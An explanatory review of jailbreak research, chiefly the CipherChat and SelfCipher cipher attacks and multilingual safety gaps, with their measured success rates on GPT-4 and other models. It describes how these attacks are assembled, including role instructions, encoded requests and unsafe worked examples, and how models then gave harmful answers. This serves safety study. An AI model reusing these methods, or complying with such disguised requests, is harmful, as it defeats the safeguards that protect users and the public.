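# How jailbreak techniques from Hong Kong and Shenzhen labs entered standard attack suites

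## Safety training, jailbreaks and attack suites

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing. A model with only that training may continue a dangerous request as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore add safety training, which fine-tunes the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples to teach it to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer such a request anyway.

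In 2023 researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, its Shenzhen campus, Tencent AI Lab and Hong Kong Baptist University published several widely cited jailbreaks. In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) wrote harmful requests in cipher. Other papers from these groups put requests into languages other than English or, in a method called DeepInception, inside nested stories. Testers have since built such techniques into attack suites, fixed collections of attacks that they run together against a model. A suite can be a software library, a research benchmark or a commercial product.

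### How a model learns to refuse

The plainest method is imitation. A developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a polite refusal, mixes the pairs into the ordinary fine-tuning data and trains the model to reproduce the answers. Formally, for each pair the training lowers the quantity

L = −Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where x is the request, y_t is the t-th token (a word or part of a word) of the desired answer, and π is the probability that the model gives that token after everything before it. Nothing in the formula mentions harm. The model becomes more likely to produce "I'm sorry" after inputs that resemble the harmful ones in its data, and the formula leaves open how far that resemblance stretches.

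Safety training doesn't need much data. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found that adding 3% safety examples, a few hundred demonstrations, made a Llama model substantially safer. With too many safety examples, models began to refuse harmless prompts that looked like harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a similar rule of thumb, that about 5% refusal pairs often yields safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts.

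Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Bai, Jones and colleagues applied it to safety in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers compare two of the assistant's answers to the same prompt and mark the more helpful or the more harmless one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions supply the reward for training the assistant. For the harmlessness data, as *Constitutional AI* (2022) explains, the workers themselves write prompts likely to draw out harmful answers. The data therefore covers only the kinds of prompts those workers thought to write, which probably include few in encodings such as Morse code.

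Newer safety training methods use more than examples of refusal. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes models that learn the text of the company's safety specifications and reason over it before answering. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) set it to r = h × s, where h scores the answer's helpfulness and s its compliance with policy, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation makes s, and therefore the reward, zero, however innocent the request appeared. They objected that plain refusal training depends too heavily on the prompt's apparent intent. For example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a technical question about firing pyrotechnics when the wording was neutral, but refused when it sounded malicious.

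*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their counterparts without that training and found that their predictions differed most over the first few tokens of an answer. A model that opens with "I cannot" will usually carry on refusing, even without safety training, so training can produce refusals while adjusting little beyond the opening. Reasoning models may have a similar weakness. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that the start of the reasoning already strongly encodes the choice to refuse or comply, and that later reasoning often has little influence on it. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three training methods on three open models. No method spread refusal beyond a few fragile components while also preserving general capability and keeping refusal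 correctable by small edits.

### Measuring an attack

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, define a jailbreak in a way that lends itself to counting. Take a prompt P that asks for something the model's training tells it to avoid. The attacker, who sees only the chat window, submits a modified prompt P′ and succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P. A test therefore needs a set of harmful requests, an attack that turns each P into a P′, a target model, and a judge: the person, classifier or language model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. In the notation of Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the attack is a transformation τ, the target is L and the judge J returns 1 or 0. With one attempt at each of n requests, the attack success rate is

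ASR = (1/n) Σ_i J(L(τ(P_i)); P_i)

Every term on the right is a choice that the experimenter makes, and each can move the result a long way.

One standard source of requests is AdvBench, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built to test their own attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It contains 500 harmful strings, which the model must print exactly for the attack to succeed, and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions, for which any reasonable attempt to comply counts as success. Other request sets can be much milder. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one of 160 supposedly harmful prompts by Chu and colleagues asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Models had answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 prompts without any attack.

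Judges vary at least as much. Early studies used string matching, which counted an answer as a success unless it opened with a stock refusal phrase (Mu, 2026, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*). Later studies used toxicity classifiers and then language models. All of these methods make errors, and each false positive inflates the success rate. There is also no agreed definition of success. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, found three in the literature: the model does not explicitly refuse, it makes a substantive attempt, or it delivers what the harmful request was after. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a stricter test, counting an answer only if it earns at least half the score of one from a model without safeguards.

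A reported success rate also means very little without the number of attempts behind it. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring attack had been allowed 392 sampled answers per request, while the other had been allowed only one. If a single try works 1% of the time, at least one of 392 independent tries works with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified requests to a small Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had a reported rate of 88% on that model, under a slightly different judge.

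A static attack applies a fixed transformation to the request, such as a cipher, while an adaptive attack revises its prompts over several tries in response to the model's replies. The 2023 techniques from Hong Kong and Shenzhen are mostly static, which makes them easy to rerun and to include in a suite. It may also make them easy to train against.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei and colleagues, who gave a talk on their paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work. Suppose a library has a chatbot trained never to reveal how a novel ends.

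Competing objectives is the failure in which a model's training to follow instructions outweighs its training to refuse. For example, a reader asks a chatbot for the ending of the novel and adds that the reply must open with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The chatbot opens that way because the phrase is harmless and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions. In the pretraining data, text that opens with cheerful agreement rarely turns into a refusal, so the most likely continuation is the novel's ending.

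Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. For example, a user might type a harmful question in Base64, an encoding that turns "hello" into "aGVsbG8=". The model learned Base64 from web text during pretraining, but its developers wrote all their refusal examples in ordinary English. The model can decode the question, and it answers because the input does not resemble anything it was trained to refuse.

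To test the idea, Wei and colleagues built attacks based on each principle, ran them on 32 harmful prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and labelled the answers by hand. They used a third label, "unclear", for replies that were off topic or showed that the model had not understood the prompt.

| Attack | GPT-4 answered | Claude v1.3 answered |
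| --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain request) | 3% | 0% |
| Dictated agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Dictated opening, but only "Hello!" | 6% | 0% |
| Rules that forbid typical refusal wording | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules, inverted | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 request and Base64 answer | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 request only | 9% | 0% |
| Popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Strongest combination on GPT-4 | 94% | 81% |
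| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The controls are the most persuasive part. Changing the dictated opening to a bare "Hello!", or reversing the rules, removes most of the effect on GPT-4, as competing objectives would predict. The Base64 results are less clear-cut, because encoding only the request did little and the attack became strong only when the answer was encoded too. Wei and colleagues suggest that a partly written answer steers the model towards or away from refusing, which the dictated openings also exploit. So even their cleanest case of mismatched generalisation seems to partly involve competing objectives.

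The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the harmful prompts under the full Base64 attack, but 91% of its replies were "unclear" because it could not follow Base64. GPT-4 could, which made it vulnerable. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not help and might hurt, because safety training has to cover each new ability. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. Scaling would not remove competing objectives either. The training objective typically includes a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model, so safety is traded off against staying close to that model.

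This explanation remains a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues had no access to the weights or training data of GPT-4 or Claude and described their confirmation as indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two failure modes as a prominent hypothesis and the specific reasons for failure as insufficiently understood. The cipher paper presents its results as confirming and extending mismatched generalisation, which multilingual attacks also fit. Wei and colleagues had already listed Morse code and translation among possible disguises. Nested stories are harder to classify because they resemble role play, which Wei and colleagues put mainly under competing objectives, but are also an unusual kind of input.

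### Four kinds of reuse

A technique can outlive its paper in several ways, and they are not equally good evidence that it still works.

The weakest form of adoption is use as a baseline in a later paper. Zou and colleagues compared their own method with a technique from Wei and colleagues, in which the prompt dictates how the model's reply should begin. Its success rate was 5.7% on GPT-3.5 and 13.1% on GPT-4, against 86.6% and 46.9% for their best ensemble. Researchers choose baselines partly because they expect to beat them, so an attack can keep being cited this way long after it has stopped working.

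A technique can also become a module in a library, where anyone can run it without reading the paper. QCRI's *Jailbroken*, a documentation page for the aiXamine testing platform, describes a module that applies several of Wei and colleagues' techniques to AdvBench (listed there as 522 questions). Inclusion in a library shows that somebody thought a technique was worth coding, but not that it works against current models.

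An attack usually goes through more selection when a benchmark uses it as a transformation. The benchmark's makers rewrite a set of seed requests with the attack and publish scores for named models. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, draws its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Maple and colleagues tried different configurations of each attack on three development models and kept those with the highest success rates, which at least checks that the attack has some effect.

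The last kind is a mention in a developer's report, such as a system card, which describes how the developer tested a model and what it found. The developer can test the model before release and change it in response. Researchers also take attacks from these reports. Wei and colleagues took one of theirs, a hostile system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation), from OpenAI's report on GPT-4.

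### What "patched" can mean

Zou and colleagues say on their project page that hand-made jailbreaks "can often easily be patched by LLM providers". This is true in one sense of "patched" and doubtful in two others.

In the narrowest sense, fixing a jailbreak means the model refuses the exact published prompt. A developer can do this by adding the prompt to the training data, or by putting a filter in front of the model without retraining it. A light rewording of the prompt may get past the fix.

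A broader patch covers a whole family of attacks, such as every cipher or every role play. Claude v1.3 came close to this in 2023. Wei and colleagues report that all their role-play attacks failed on it, including ones that worked on GPT-4. But it also refused a harmless control request in role-play form, which suggests that it had learned to reject the format. For each of the 32 harmful prompts, some other attack succeeded. In 2026, MLCommons found that three of the eight systems it tested gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues could not tell whether these systems were robust, had failed to understand the rewritten prompts, or were refusing anything that looked like a jailbreak. Attacks from different families can also be combined. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that attacks a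 model resists one at a time can succeed together, because the combination is less like anything in its safety training.

A jailbreak is patched in the deepest sense when the developer has closed the underlying gap, so that the model recognises a harmful request in any form it can understand. For mismatched generalisation, this is the parity between safety and capability that Wei and colleagues asked for. It is much harder to demonstrate than the other two senses. A tester would have to try unpublished disguises that the model can read, because a model that cannot read a cipher has not been patched against it in any sense. The tester would also have to check that the model still answers harmless requests in the same disguises.

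The papers from Hong Kong and Shenzhen may have exposed a gap in safety training that is still open, or they may have supplied prompts, and families of prompts, that vendors soon trained their models to refuse. If the gap is still open, new ciphers, neglected languages and unfamiliar framings should work on newer models even where the 2023 versions fail. If vendors have closed it, those variants should fail too, and the techniques would remain in attack suites more because old code is convenient to reuse than because the models are still vulnerable.

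## August 2023: talking to GPT-4 in cipher

The cipher attack is the oldest of the three techniques. In August 2023 Youliang Yuan and colleagues posted CipherChat, a method for holding a whole conversation with a chatbot in cipher. Yuan and the corresponding author, Pinjia He, worked at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. Wenxuan Wang and Jen-tse Huang were at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and Wenxiang Jiao, Shuming Shi and Zhaopeng Tu were at Tencent AI Lab, where Yuan, Wang and Huang were interns. The team published a revised version in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

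Their reasoning applied mismatched generalisation to codes. A model that can converse in Morse code might keep its abilities there and lose its refusals.

### Earlier encoding attacks

Yuan and colleagues credit the people who had tried encoded requests before them. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the computer scientist Boaz Barak posted on Twitter: "Another jailbreak for GPT4: Talk to it in Morse code". That July, Wei and colleagues reported their Base64 tests, along with one using ROT13, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. ROT13 mostly confused the models. GPT-4 answered 16% of the harmful requests, but 62% of its replies were "unclear". For Claude v1.3 the figures were 3% and 91%. Wei and colleagues guessed that GPT-5 might manage ROT13 where GPT-4 could not.

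CipherChat mainly added preparation. In their basic Base64 attack, Wei and colleagues had put a single line of instruction before the encoded request, whereas Yuan and colleagues first taught the model the code and gave it worked examples. With that help, GPT-4 gave natural and relevant answers 94% of the time in a Caesar cipher, which works like ROT13 with a different shift. The two studies used different requests and possibly different versions of GPT-4, so the teaching may not explain all of the large difference between their results.

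Yuan and colleagues also measured comprehension separately from safety and ran tests in both Chinese and English. They also tested a variant that contains no cipher, which is the most puzzling part of the paper.

### How CipherChat works

The prompt has three parts before the request. The first tells the model to act as an expert in the cipher and converse in it. In early trials without this instruction, models tended to translate the encoded text into ordinary language. The second part briefly explains the cipher's rule, and the third gives a few encoded examples, each a question with an answer.

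The examples show the model how to write in the cipher. Human annotators wrote the answers to be unsafe, so the examples also show the model an assistant that complies with harmful requests.

A program then encodes the request itself. In a Caesar cipher with a shift of 3, each letter moves three places along the alphabet, so "garden" becomes "jdughq". The model replies in the same cipher, and a decoder moves each letter three places back. The study also used Morse code, Atbash (which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on) and ASCII, which gives every English letter a number. For Chinese, Yuan and colleagues used computer encodings such as Unicode.

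Yuan and colleagues noticed that models made mistakes when writing in cipher, which left typos in the decoded text. Decoding with GPT-4 produced cleaner text but cost more, so they kept using fixed rules to decode.

SelfCipher is the variant without a code. It keeps the role and the unsafe examples, but the instruction, examples, request and reply are all in plain English or Chinese. The model is told that the conversation is in a code, but not which one.

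Yuan and colleagues released their code and data, whereas Wei and colleagues had withheld the prompts for their strongest attacks. Yuan and colleagues argued that open discussion of weaknesses helps make future systems more robust. The release also made CipherChat easy to reuse.

### What the tests found

The requests came from a benchmark for assessing the safety of Chinese language models. Yuan and colleagues used 2,189 of them, 199 from each of 11 domains such as crime, privacy and insults. They removed items tied to Chinese culture and made an English version with Google Translate, which they corrected by hand. The main targets were the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The researchers included three examples in each prompt and turned off the models' randomness.

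GPT-4 also judged whether each answer was unsafe. Yuan and colleagues checked its judgments against those of human annotators in the crime domain. GPT-4's accuracy averaged 96.3%, but it was 79.2% on GPT-3.5's answers in ASCII.

The results for crime requests in English were as follows. An answer counts as readable if human annotators, checking a sample of 50, found it natural and relevant. The unsafe share is out of all answers, readable or not. A dash marks ciphers in which the model produced hardly any readable answers.

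| Cipher | Readable, GPT-3.5 | Readable, GPT-4 | Unsafe, GPT-3.5 | Unsafe, GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| None, with unsafe examples | 100% | 100% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Atbash | 0% | 24% | – | – |
| Morse | 0% | 86% | – | 55.3% |
| Caesar | 0% | 94% | – | 73.4% |
| ASCII | 48% | 100% | 37.2% | 68.3% |
| SelfCipher | 100% | 96% | 38.2% | 70.9% |

In the second row, the control, three unsafe examples in plain English barely changed GPT-4's responses, so the examples alone cannot explain the other results. The ranking of the ciphers is less reliable, because with 199 requests the gap of about five points between Caesar and ASCII could easily be chance. According to the abstract, SelfCipher outperformed the human ciphers "in almost all cases", but on GPT-4 in this domain it scored slightly below Caesar.

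The paper's most striking figure is an unsafe rate of almost 100% in several domains, including insults and mental health. It is hard to compare with an ordinary attack success rate because many of the benchmark's messages are not harmful requests. In one message from the physical harm domain, the user asks whether using a phone for a long time affects eyesight. GPT-4 normally answered sensibly, but under SelfCipher it answered with contempt. The unsafe examples plainly encouraged this bad behaviour, but the attack did not have to overcome a refusal.

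The crime results are closer to what people usually mean by a jailbreak, but the judge decided only whether an answer was toxic, not whether it would help a criminal. Yuan and colleagues quote an answer about counterfeit money that consists of a few lines of generic advice.

The readability figures may be the more lasting contribution. GPT-3.5 could not hold a conversation in Morse, Caesar or Atbash, so its lack of unsafe answers in those ciphers is not evidence about its safety training. The older text-davinci-003 gave readable answers to only 8% of requests in Caesar and 10% in ASCII. Llama 2 chat models of three sizes gave readable answers to none of the requests in Caesar and at most 6% in ASCII.

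GPT-4 did understand the ciphers. Given 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a general benchmark, it succeeded at 98% in ASCII and 84% in Caesar. GPT-3.5 succeeded at 37% in ASCII and produced nothing readable in Caesar.

### How much of the effect comes from the cipher?

A CipherChat prompt changes several things at once, so a high unsafe rate doesn't show that the encoding caused it. To separate the parts, Yuan and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time. These are GPT-4's unsafe rates on the English crime requests:

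| Set-up | Morse | Caesar | ASCII | SelfCipher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 55.3% | 73.4% | 68.3% | 70.9% |
| No role instruction | 60.8% | 52.8% | 57.8% | 1.0% |
| No examples | – | – | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| Safe examples instead | 39.7% | 25.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The best evidence that the cipher has an effect is a comparison that Yuan and colleagues don't draw out. Without the role instruction, GPT-4 still gave unsafe answers to between 53% and 61% of the requests when the prompt's unsafe examples were encoded, and to 1% when they were in plain English. The two set-ups differ little apart from the encoding, so the encoding must matter a great deal.

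When safe examples replaced the unsafe ones, the attack's success rate fell from 68.3% to 2.0% with ASCII and from 73.4% to 25.6% with the Caesar cipher. For ASCII, the code with safe examples and the unsafe examples without a code each almost never worked, but the two together worked on about two thirds of the requests. That result can't sensibly be divided into a share due to the cipher and a share due to the examples. A plausible explanation is that safety training enables the model to detect unsafe examples in plain English but not in code, where they can then set the pattern for the next answer.

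Yuan and colleagues also varied the number of examples. In ASCII, one unsafe example raised GPT-4's rate from 6.5% to 57.8%, and five raised it to 78.9%. In Morse, the rate stayed between 53% and 60% whether the prompt held one example or five.

Morse also kept the most of its effect when the examples were safe, at 39.7%. GPT-4 read Morse least well of the three ciphers, while ASCII, which it read perfectly, lost nearly all its effect. Perhaps refusals return when the model can decode a cipher easily. Three ciphers are too few to tell, and GPT-3.5 behaved differently, giving 22.6% unsafe answers in ASCII even after safe examples. A cipher can be a much weaker attack without its unsafe examples, which matters for anyone who reuses these ciphers, as the refusal benchmark SORRY-Bench did in 2024.

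Other teams have since found a similar mixture of causes. *SeqAR* (2024), which presents a method for generating role-play characters automatically, reports that Morse code alone succeeded on 30% of requests to GPT-4, and credits the role-play template for the higher rate when the two were combined. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) describes tests in which models had to write their answers in a Caesar cipher. Among requests that the models had understood, the cipher almost doubled the success rate. Across all requests it made no notable difference, probably because the models so often failed at the cipher itself. These results are good evidence that the encoding has an effect, but studies that ignore comprehension can miss it.

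#### SelfCipher's missing cipher

SelfCipher is harder to explain by the usual form of mismatched generalisation, because every word is in a language that the safety training covers. It also depends on all of its parts. Removing the role instruction cut GPT-4's unsafe rate from 70.9% to 1.0%, and removing the examples cut it to 3.0%. When Yuan and colleagues kept the instruction but replaced the name of the supposed code with "English", the rate again fell to 1.0%. In Chinese, the equivalent change cut the rate from 53.3% to 9.6%.

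Yuan and colleagues suggest that language models have their own "secret cipher", which the instruction brings out. As evidence, they show GPT-4 replying in strings of scrambled characters to messages in similar strings. In the first version of the paper, they also asked GPT-4 for sample translations into its own language. It produced a Caesar cipher with a shift of 13, but the mapping changed between attempts. They added that they could not claim causality.

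It seems more likely that SelfCipher works as a kind of role play. The instruction sets up a pretence that ordinary language is code, the examples show how an assistant behaves within that pretence, and the model follows them. SelfCipher would then be closer to competing objectives than to the Morse and Caesar attacks. One of the paper's own checks offers weak evidence for this, since it used only a single request. The model gave an unsafe answer when "cipher" was replaced with a made-up word or with "fake language", but refused when it was replaced with "human language". Yuan and colleagues instead took this as a sign that telling a model to leave natural language is enough to get past training conducted in natural language.

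#### Claude 2 read the code and refused

A model must be able to read a cipher for this attack to work, but that ability does not make it comply. The strongest example in the paper is Anthropic's Claude 2, which gave readable answers to 96% of the crime requests in ASCII, almost as many as GPT-4. None of those answers were unsafe, though 6% of its answers under SelfCipher were.

The paper does not explain the difference. One possible explanation is that CipherChat opens by assigning a role, and Claude v1.3 had already shown resistance to role play. But that resistance had not extended to encodings sent without a role, since the full Base64 attack had often worked on Claude v1.3. Anthropic may have trained Claude 2 on encoded requests, or the model's refusals may have generalised better, but nobody outside the company could check.

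### Are abler models more exposed?

In the first version of the paper, Yuan and colleagues concluded that more powerful models are more vulnerable to cipher attacks because they understand the ciphers better. The published version omits this from the conclusion, but the argument still appears in the text and title.

The paper's numbers support only part of this claim. In ASCII, GPT-4's unsafe rate was nearly twice GPT-3.5's, but GPT-3.5 produced readable answers less than half the time. Dividing each unsafe rate by the share of readable answers gives roughly 78% for GPT-3.5 and 68% for GPT-4. This calculation is crude because the two shares come from different samples and the judge was least reliable on these GPT-3.5 answers. It still suggests that GPT-4 was more exposed because it could read ASCII, not because it was more likely to comply with what it read.

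SelfCipher requires no decoding, yet GPT-4 still gave unsafe answers to it far more often than GPT-3.5 did, at 70.9% against 38.2%. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's better grasp of instructions. For Chinese crime requests in Unicode, GPT-4 gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-3.5, 10.7% against 26.6%, even though it read the encoding better. Its average unsafe rate across all 11 domains was much higher than GPT-3.5's.

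Later models can decode more ciphers. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (2025) describes an attempt in May 2023 that failed because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 could not handle the encoded messages and gave safe but irrelevant replies. By late 2024, the approach worked on most of the models tested. Anthropic researchers found a similar difference within one model family. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.5 decoded ciphers that the weaker Haiku 4.5 could not.

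This growth in ability has overturned another of CipherChat's findings. A cipher that Yuan and colleagues made by randomly scrambling the alphabet failed even with more than ten examples, so they concluded that character-level ciphers work only if the model has met them in pretraining. Rivasseau (2026) found in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* that newer models can follow made-up ciphers that GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 answered only with gibberish. The earlier conclusion was probably right about GPT-4 and wrong as a general rule, as one would expect if ability sets the limit.

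More capable models do not always comply more with encoded requests. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) tested 11 older encoding attacks, including Morse, Caesar and SelfCipher, on five models, and counted a request as a success if any of the 11 worked. On 50 requests from AdvBench, the success rate was 20% for Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude model tested, and 0% for the more capable Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's models showed the reverse order, with 18% for GPT-4o and 6% for the smaller GPT-4o mini. On a second set of 320 requests, the attacks succeeded on 21% to 40% for the three Claude models, so the zeros partly reflect the choice of requests.

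Huang and colleagues then taught the models newly invented encodings within the prompt. They report that more capable models were more severely affected, and the highest success rate, 86.3% on the larger set, was against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the success rates in their table do not rise consistently with capability. The attack succeeded less often against Claude 3 Opus than against Haiku, and less often against GPT-4o than against GPT-4o mini, even with slightly more attempts per request on GPT-4o. There is firmer evidence that the most effective encodings became more complex as the target models became more capable.

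*When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separated decoding from compliance more carefully, recording how often each model recovered the original request and how often it answered harmfully. GPT-4o decoded every request in Base64 but gave harmful answers to only 10%. On a new cipher that replaces whole words, GPT-4o decoded 98% and complied with 40%, while Google's smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash decoded 92% and complied with 66%. When two models decoded a cipher about equally well, the larger one tended to be safer.

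When Handa and colleagues stacked one cipher on another, only GPT-4o could read the result consistently, and its compliance rose to as much as 78%. A more capable model can therefore be safer in familiar codes but more vulnerable in codes that only it can read. The title's phrase "too smart to be safe" fits the second case well but is misleading about familiar codes.

### Safety training in code as a remedy

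As a remedy, Yuan and colleagues proposed that developers apply their usual safety methods, including fine-tuning on examples of refusal, human feedback and red-teaming, to encoded data as well. They called this a promising direction but did not test it.

GPT-4o gave harmful answers 10% of the time in Base64, which is the kind of result the remedy should produce. Handa and colleagues interpret it that way, noting that success rates for common encodings had fallen since the earlier papers and that developers can easily add such encodings to their training data. Their interpretation is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect. OpenAI did not disclose its training data, and GPT-4o might instead have learned to recognise harmful requests more generally. But its rate of harmful answers rose to 40% in the new word cipher, though it could decode both almost perfectly. A model that refused on the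 basis of meaning alone should have given harmful answers about equally often in both.

If training on codes protects mainly against the codes in the training data, developers have too many to cover. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, ways to rearrange the English alphabet, and more codes are possible with numbers or combined ciphers. A developer could train on a varied sample and hope that the model learns to refuse in codes it has never seen, but CipherChat offers no evidence on whether that works.

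Wei and colleagues had already pointed out a related problem in July 2023, which affects filters placed in front of the model. If the filter runs on a weaker model that cannot decode Base64, it cannot flag a harmful request written in Base64. They added that even skilled human labellers may struggle with disguised text without help.

Training on encoded data could also teach a model to reject any encoded request, harmless or not. Handa and colleagues checked for this by rewriting their 50 harmful requests into safe ones that kept the alarming words. The models wrongly treated at most 16% of these as unsafe in any one cipher. But the check covered only five new or uncommon ciphers, some of which Gemini could barely read. It left out Base64 and the other common encodings, where developers are most likely to have trained models to refuse.

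## October 2023: the same request in other languages

CipherChat had to teach GPT-4 each code before using it, but the model had already learned natural languages in pretraining, quite possibly with very few examples of refusal to go with them. In October 2023, three teams posted papers on whether that leaves a gap in safety training. They used different requests, languages and judges, and all three found that chatbots gave more harmful answers outside English. One of the papers is clearly from Hong Kong, but the other two are the ones credited in the attack tools.

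### XSafety, a benchmark in ten languages

The Hong Kong paper is *All Languages Matter* (2023), by Wenxuan Wang and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, its Shenzhen campus and Tencent AI Lab. Five of its seven authors had also worked on CipherChat. The paper introduced XSafety, a test set with 2,800 items in each of ten widely spoken languages, 200 for each of 14 safety issues. Thirteen of the issues come from the Chinese test set that also supplied CipherChat's requests, and the other, on everyday physical dangers, comes from an English test set. Wang and colleagues removed items tied to China, ran the rest through Google Translate and paid professional translators $3,000 to proofread the results.

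XSafety is a benchmark, not an attack. It gives a model the same questions translated into each language and compares the answers. Many of the items, like many in CipherChat's tests, aren't harmful requests. In one, a user remarks that life feels meaningless. Six of the benchmark's 14 safety issues involve tricks, such as telling the model to ignore a question and print a given sentence, but each trick is the same in every language.

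Google Translate put each answer into English, and ChatGPT then judged whether it was safe. ChatGPT agreed with human annotators on 88.5% of 1,400 cases. GPT-4 might have been a harsher judge. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wang's doctoral thesis (2024), describes a check of 100 answers on which the two models disagreed. Human annotators considered 88 of them safe, and GPT-4 had wrongly marked 70 of those as unsafe.

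The ChatGPT under test was the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Yuan and colleagues had also used. It gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the items in English, 37.4% in Bengali and 15.9% on average across the nine languages other than English. The other three models had higher averages outside English:

- Google's PaLM 2 averaged 18.7%, against 10.3% in English.
- The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model averaged 23.6%, against 14.6%. It did not support Arabic or Bengali, so its average leaves them out.
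- Vicuna, an open chatbot built on the first Llama model, averaged 33.4%, against 6.0%.

The automatic judge errs on more than one answer in ten, which makes it imprecise for measuring rates of 8% or 15%. Wang and colleagues therefore had two annotators label 4,000 answers from ChatGPT and Llama 2, covering eight languages and five safety issues. For ChatGPT, the annotators found 2.3% of the English answers unsafe and an average of 8.5% in the other seven languages. The automatic judge's figures for the same answers were 2.0% and 10.4%, so the human labels also show a gap, though a slightly smaller one. The eight languages did not include Bengali or Arabic, so the most striking number in the paper lacks this support.

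Some of the gap also has nothing to do with refusal. The items on physical dangers are multiple-choice questions, such as whether antifreeze or a blanket is the unsafe way to keep warm, and a wrong choice counts as an unsafe answer. This was ChatGPT's worst category outside English. Guessing between two options would add about 3.6 percentage points to a model's overall unsafe rate, so poor comprehension of Bengali would make a model look less safe in that language.

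### Why refusals carry over poorly

Safety training in English carries over to other languages to some extent, or ChatGPT would have done far worse in French and Spanish. Wang and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to the small amount of text in other languages that the models were trained on, combined with safety training that was mostly in English.

The likely reason is that refusals spread mainly to inputs that the model represents internally much like its English training examples. A model that has read a great deal of French probably represents a French request much like the English original, so it refuses both. In a language it has barely read, the link is weaker, and the model may understand enough of the request to answer it without connecting it to anything it learned to refuse. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) attribute the limits of current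 jailbreak detectors to a similar scatter of representations, and they still describe safety training as concentrated in a few dominant languages.

If scarce training text alone explained the unsafe responses, the unsafe rate should rise steadily as a language's share of that text falls. OpenAI did not publish the mix of languages in ChatGPT's training text, so Wang and colleagues used the mix for the older GPT-3 as a guide.

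| Language | Share of GPT-3's training text | ChatGPT's unsafe rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 92.65% | 1.0% |
| French | 1.82% | 13.7% |
| German | 1.47% | 14.7% |
| Spanish | 0.77% | 8.5% |
| Russian | 0.19% | 12.5% |
| Japanese | 0.11% | 21.0% |
| Chinese | 0.10% | 8.1% |
| Arabic | 0.03% | 9.2% |
| Hindi | 0.01% | 18.3% |
| Bengali | under 0.01% | 37.4% |

Safety follows the amount of training data only at the two ends of the table. ChatGPT was safer in Arabic than in French, although GPT-3's training data contained about 60 times as much French. OpenAI's safety data may have included some Arabic and Chinese, or GPT-3's training mix may be a poor guide to ChatGPT's. Scarce data explains why Bengali is at the bottom, but the paper does not show that safety rises steadily with the amount of data.

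As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose adding an English instruction that tells ChatGPT to think in English and then answer in the user's language. This is also a rough test of their explanation. If the model has already learned to refuse but does so mostly in English, the instruction should restore the refusals, and it largely did. The average unsafe rate fell by 42%, from 16.8% to 9.7%, and the replies began to resemble the English ones, including the opening apology.

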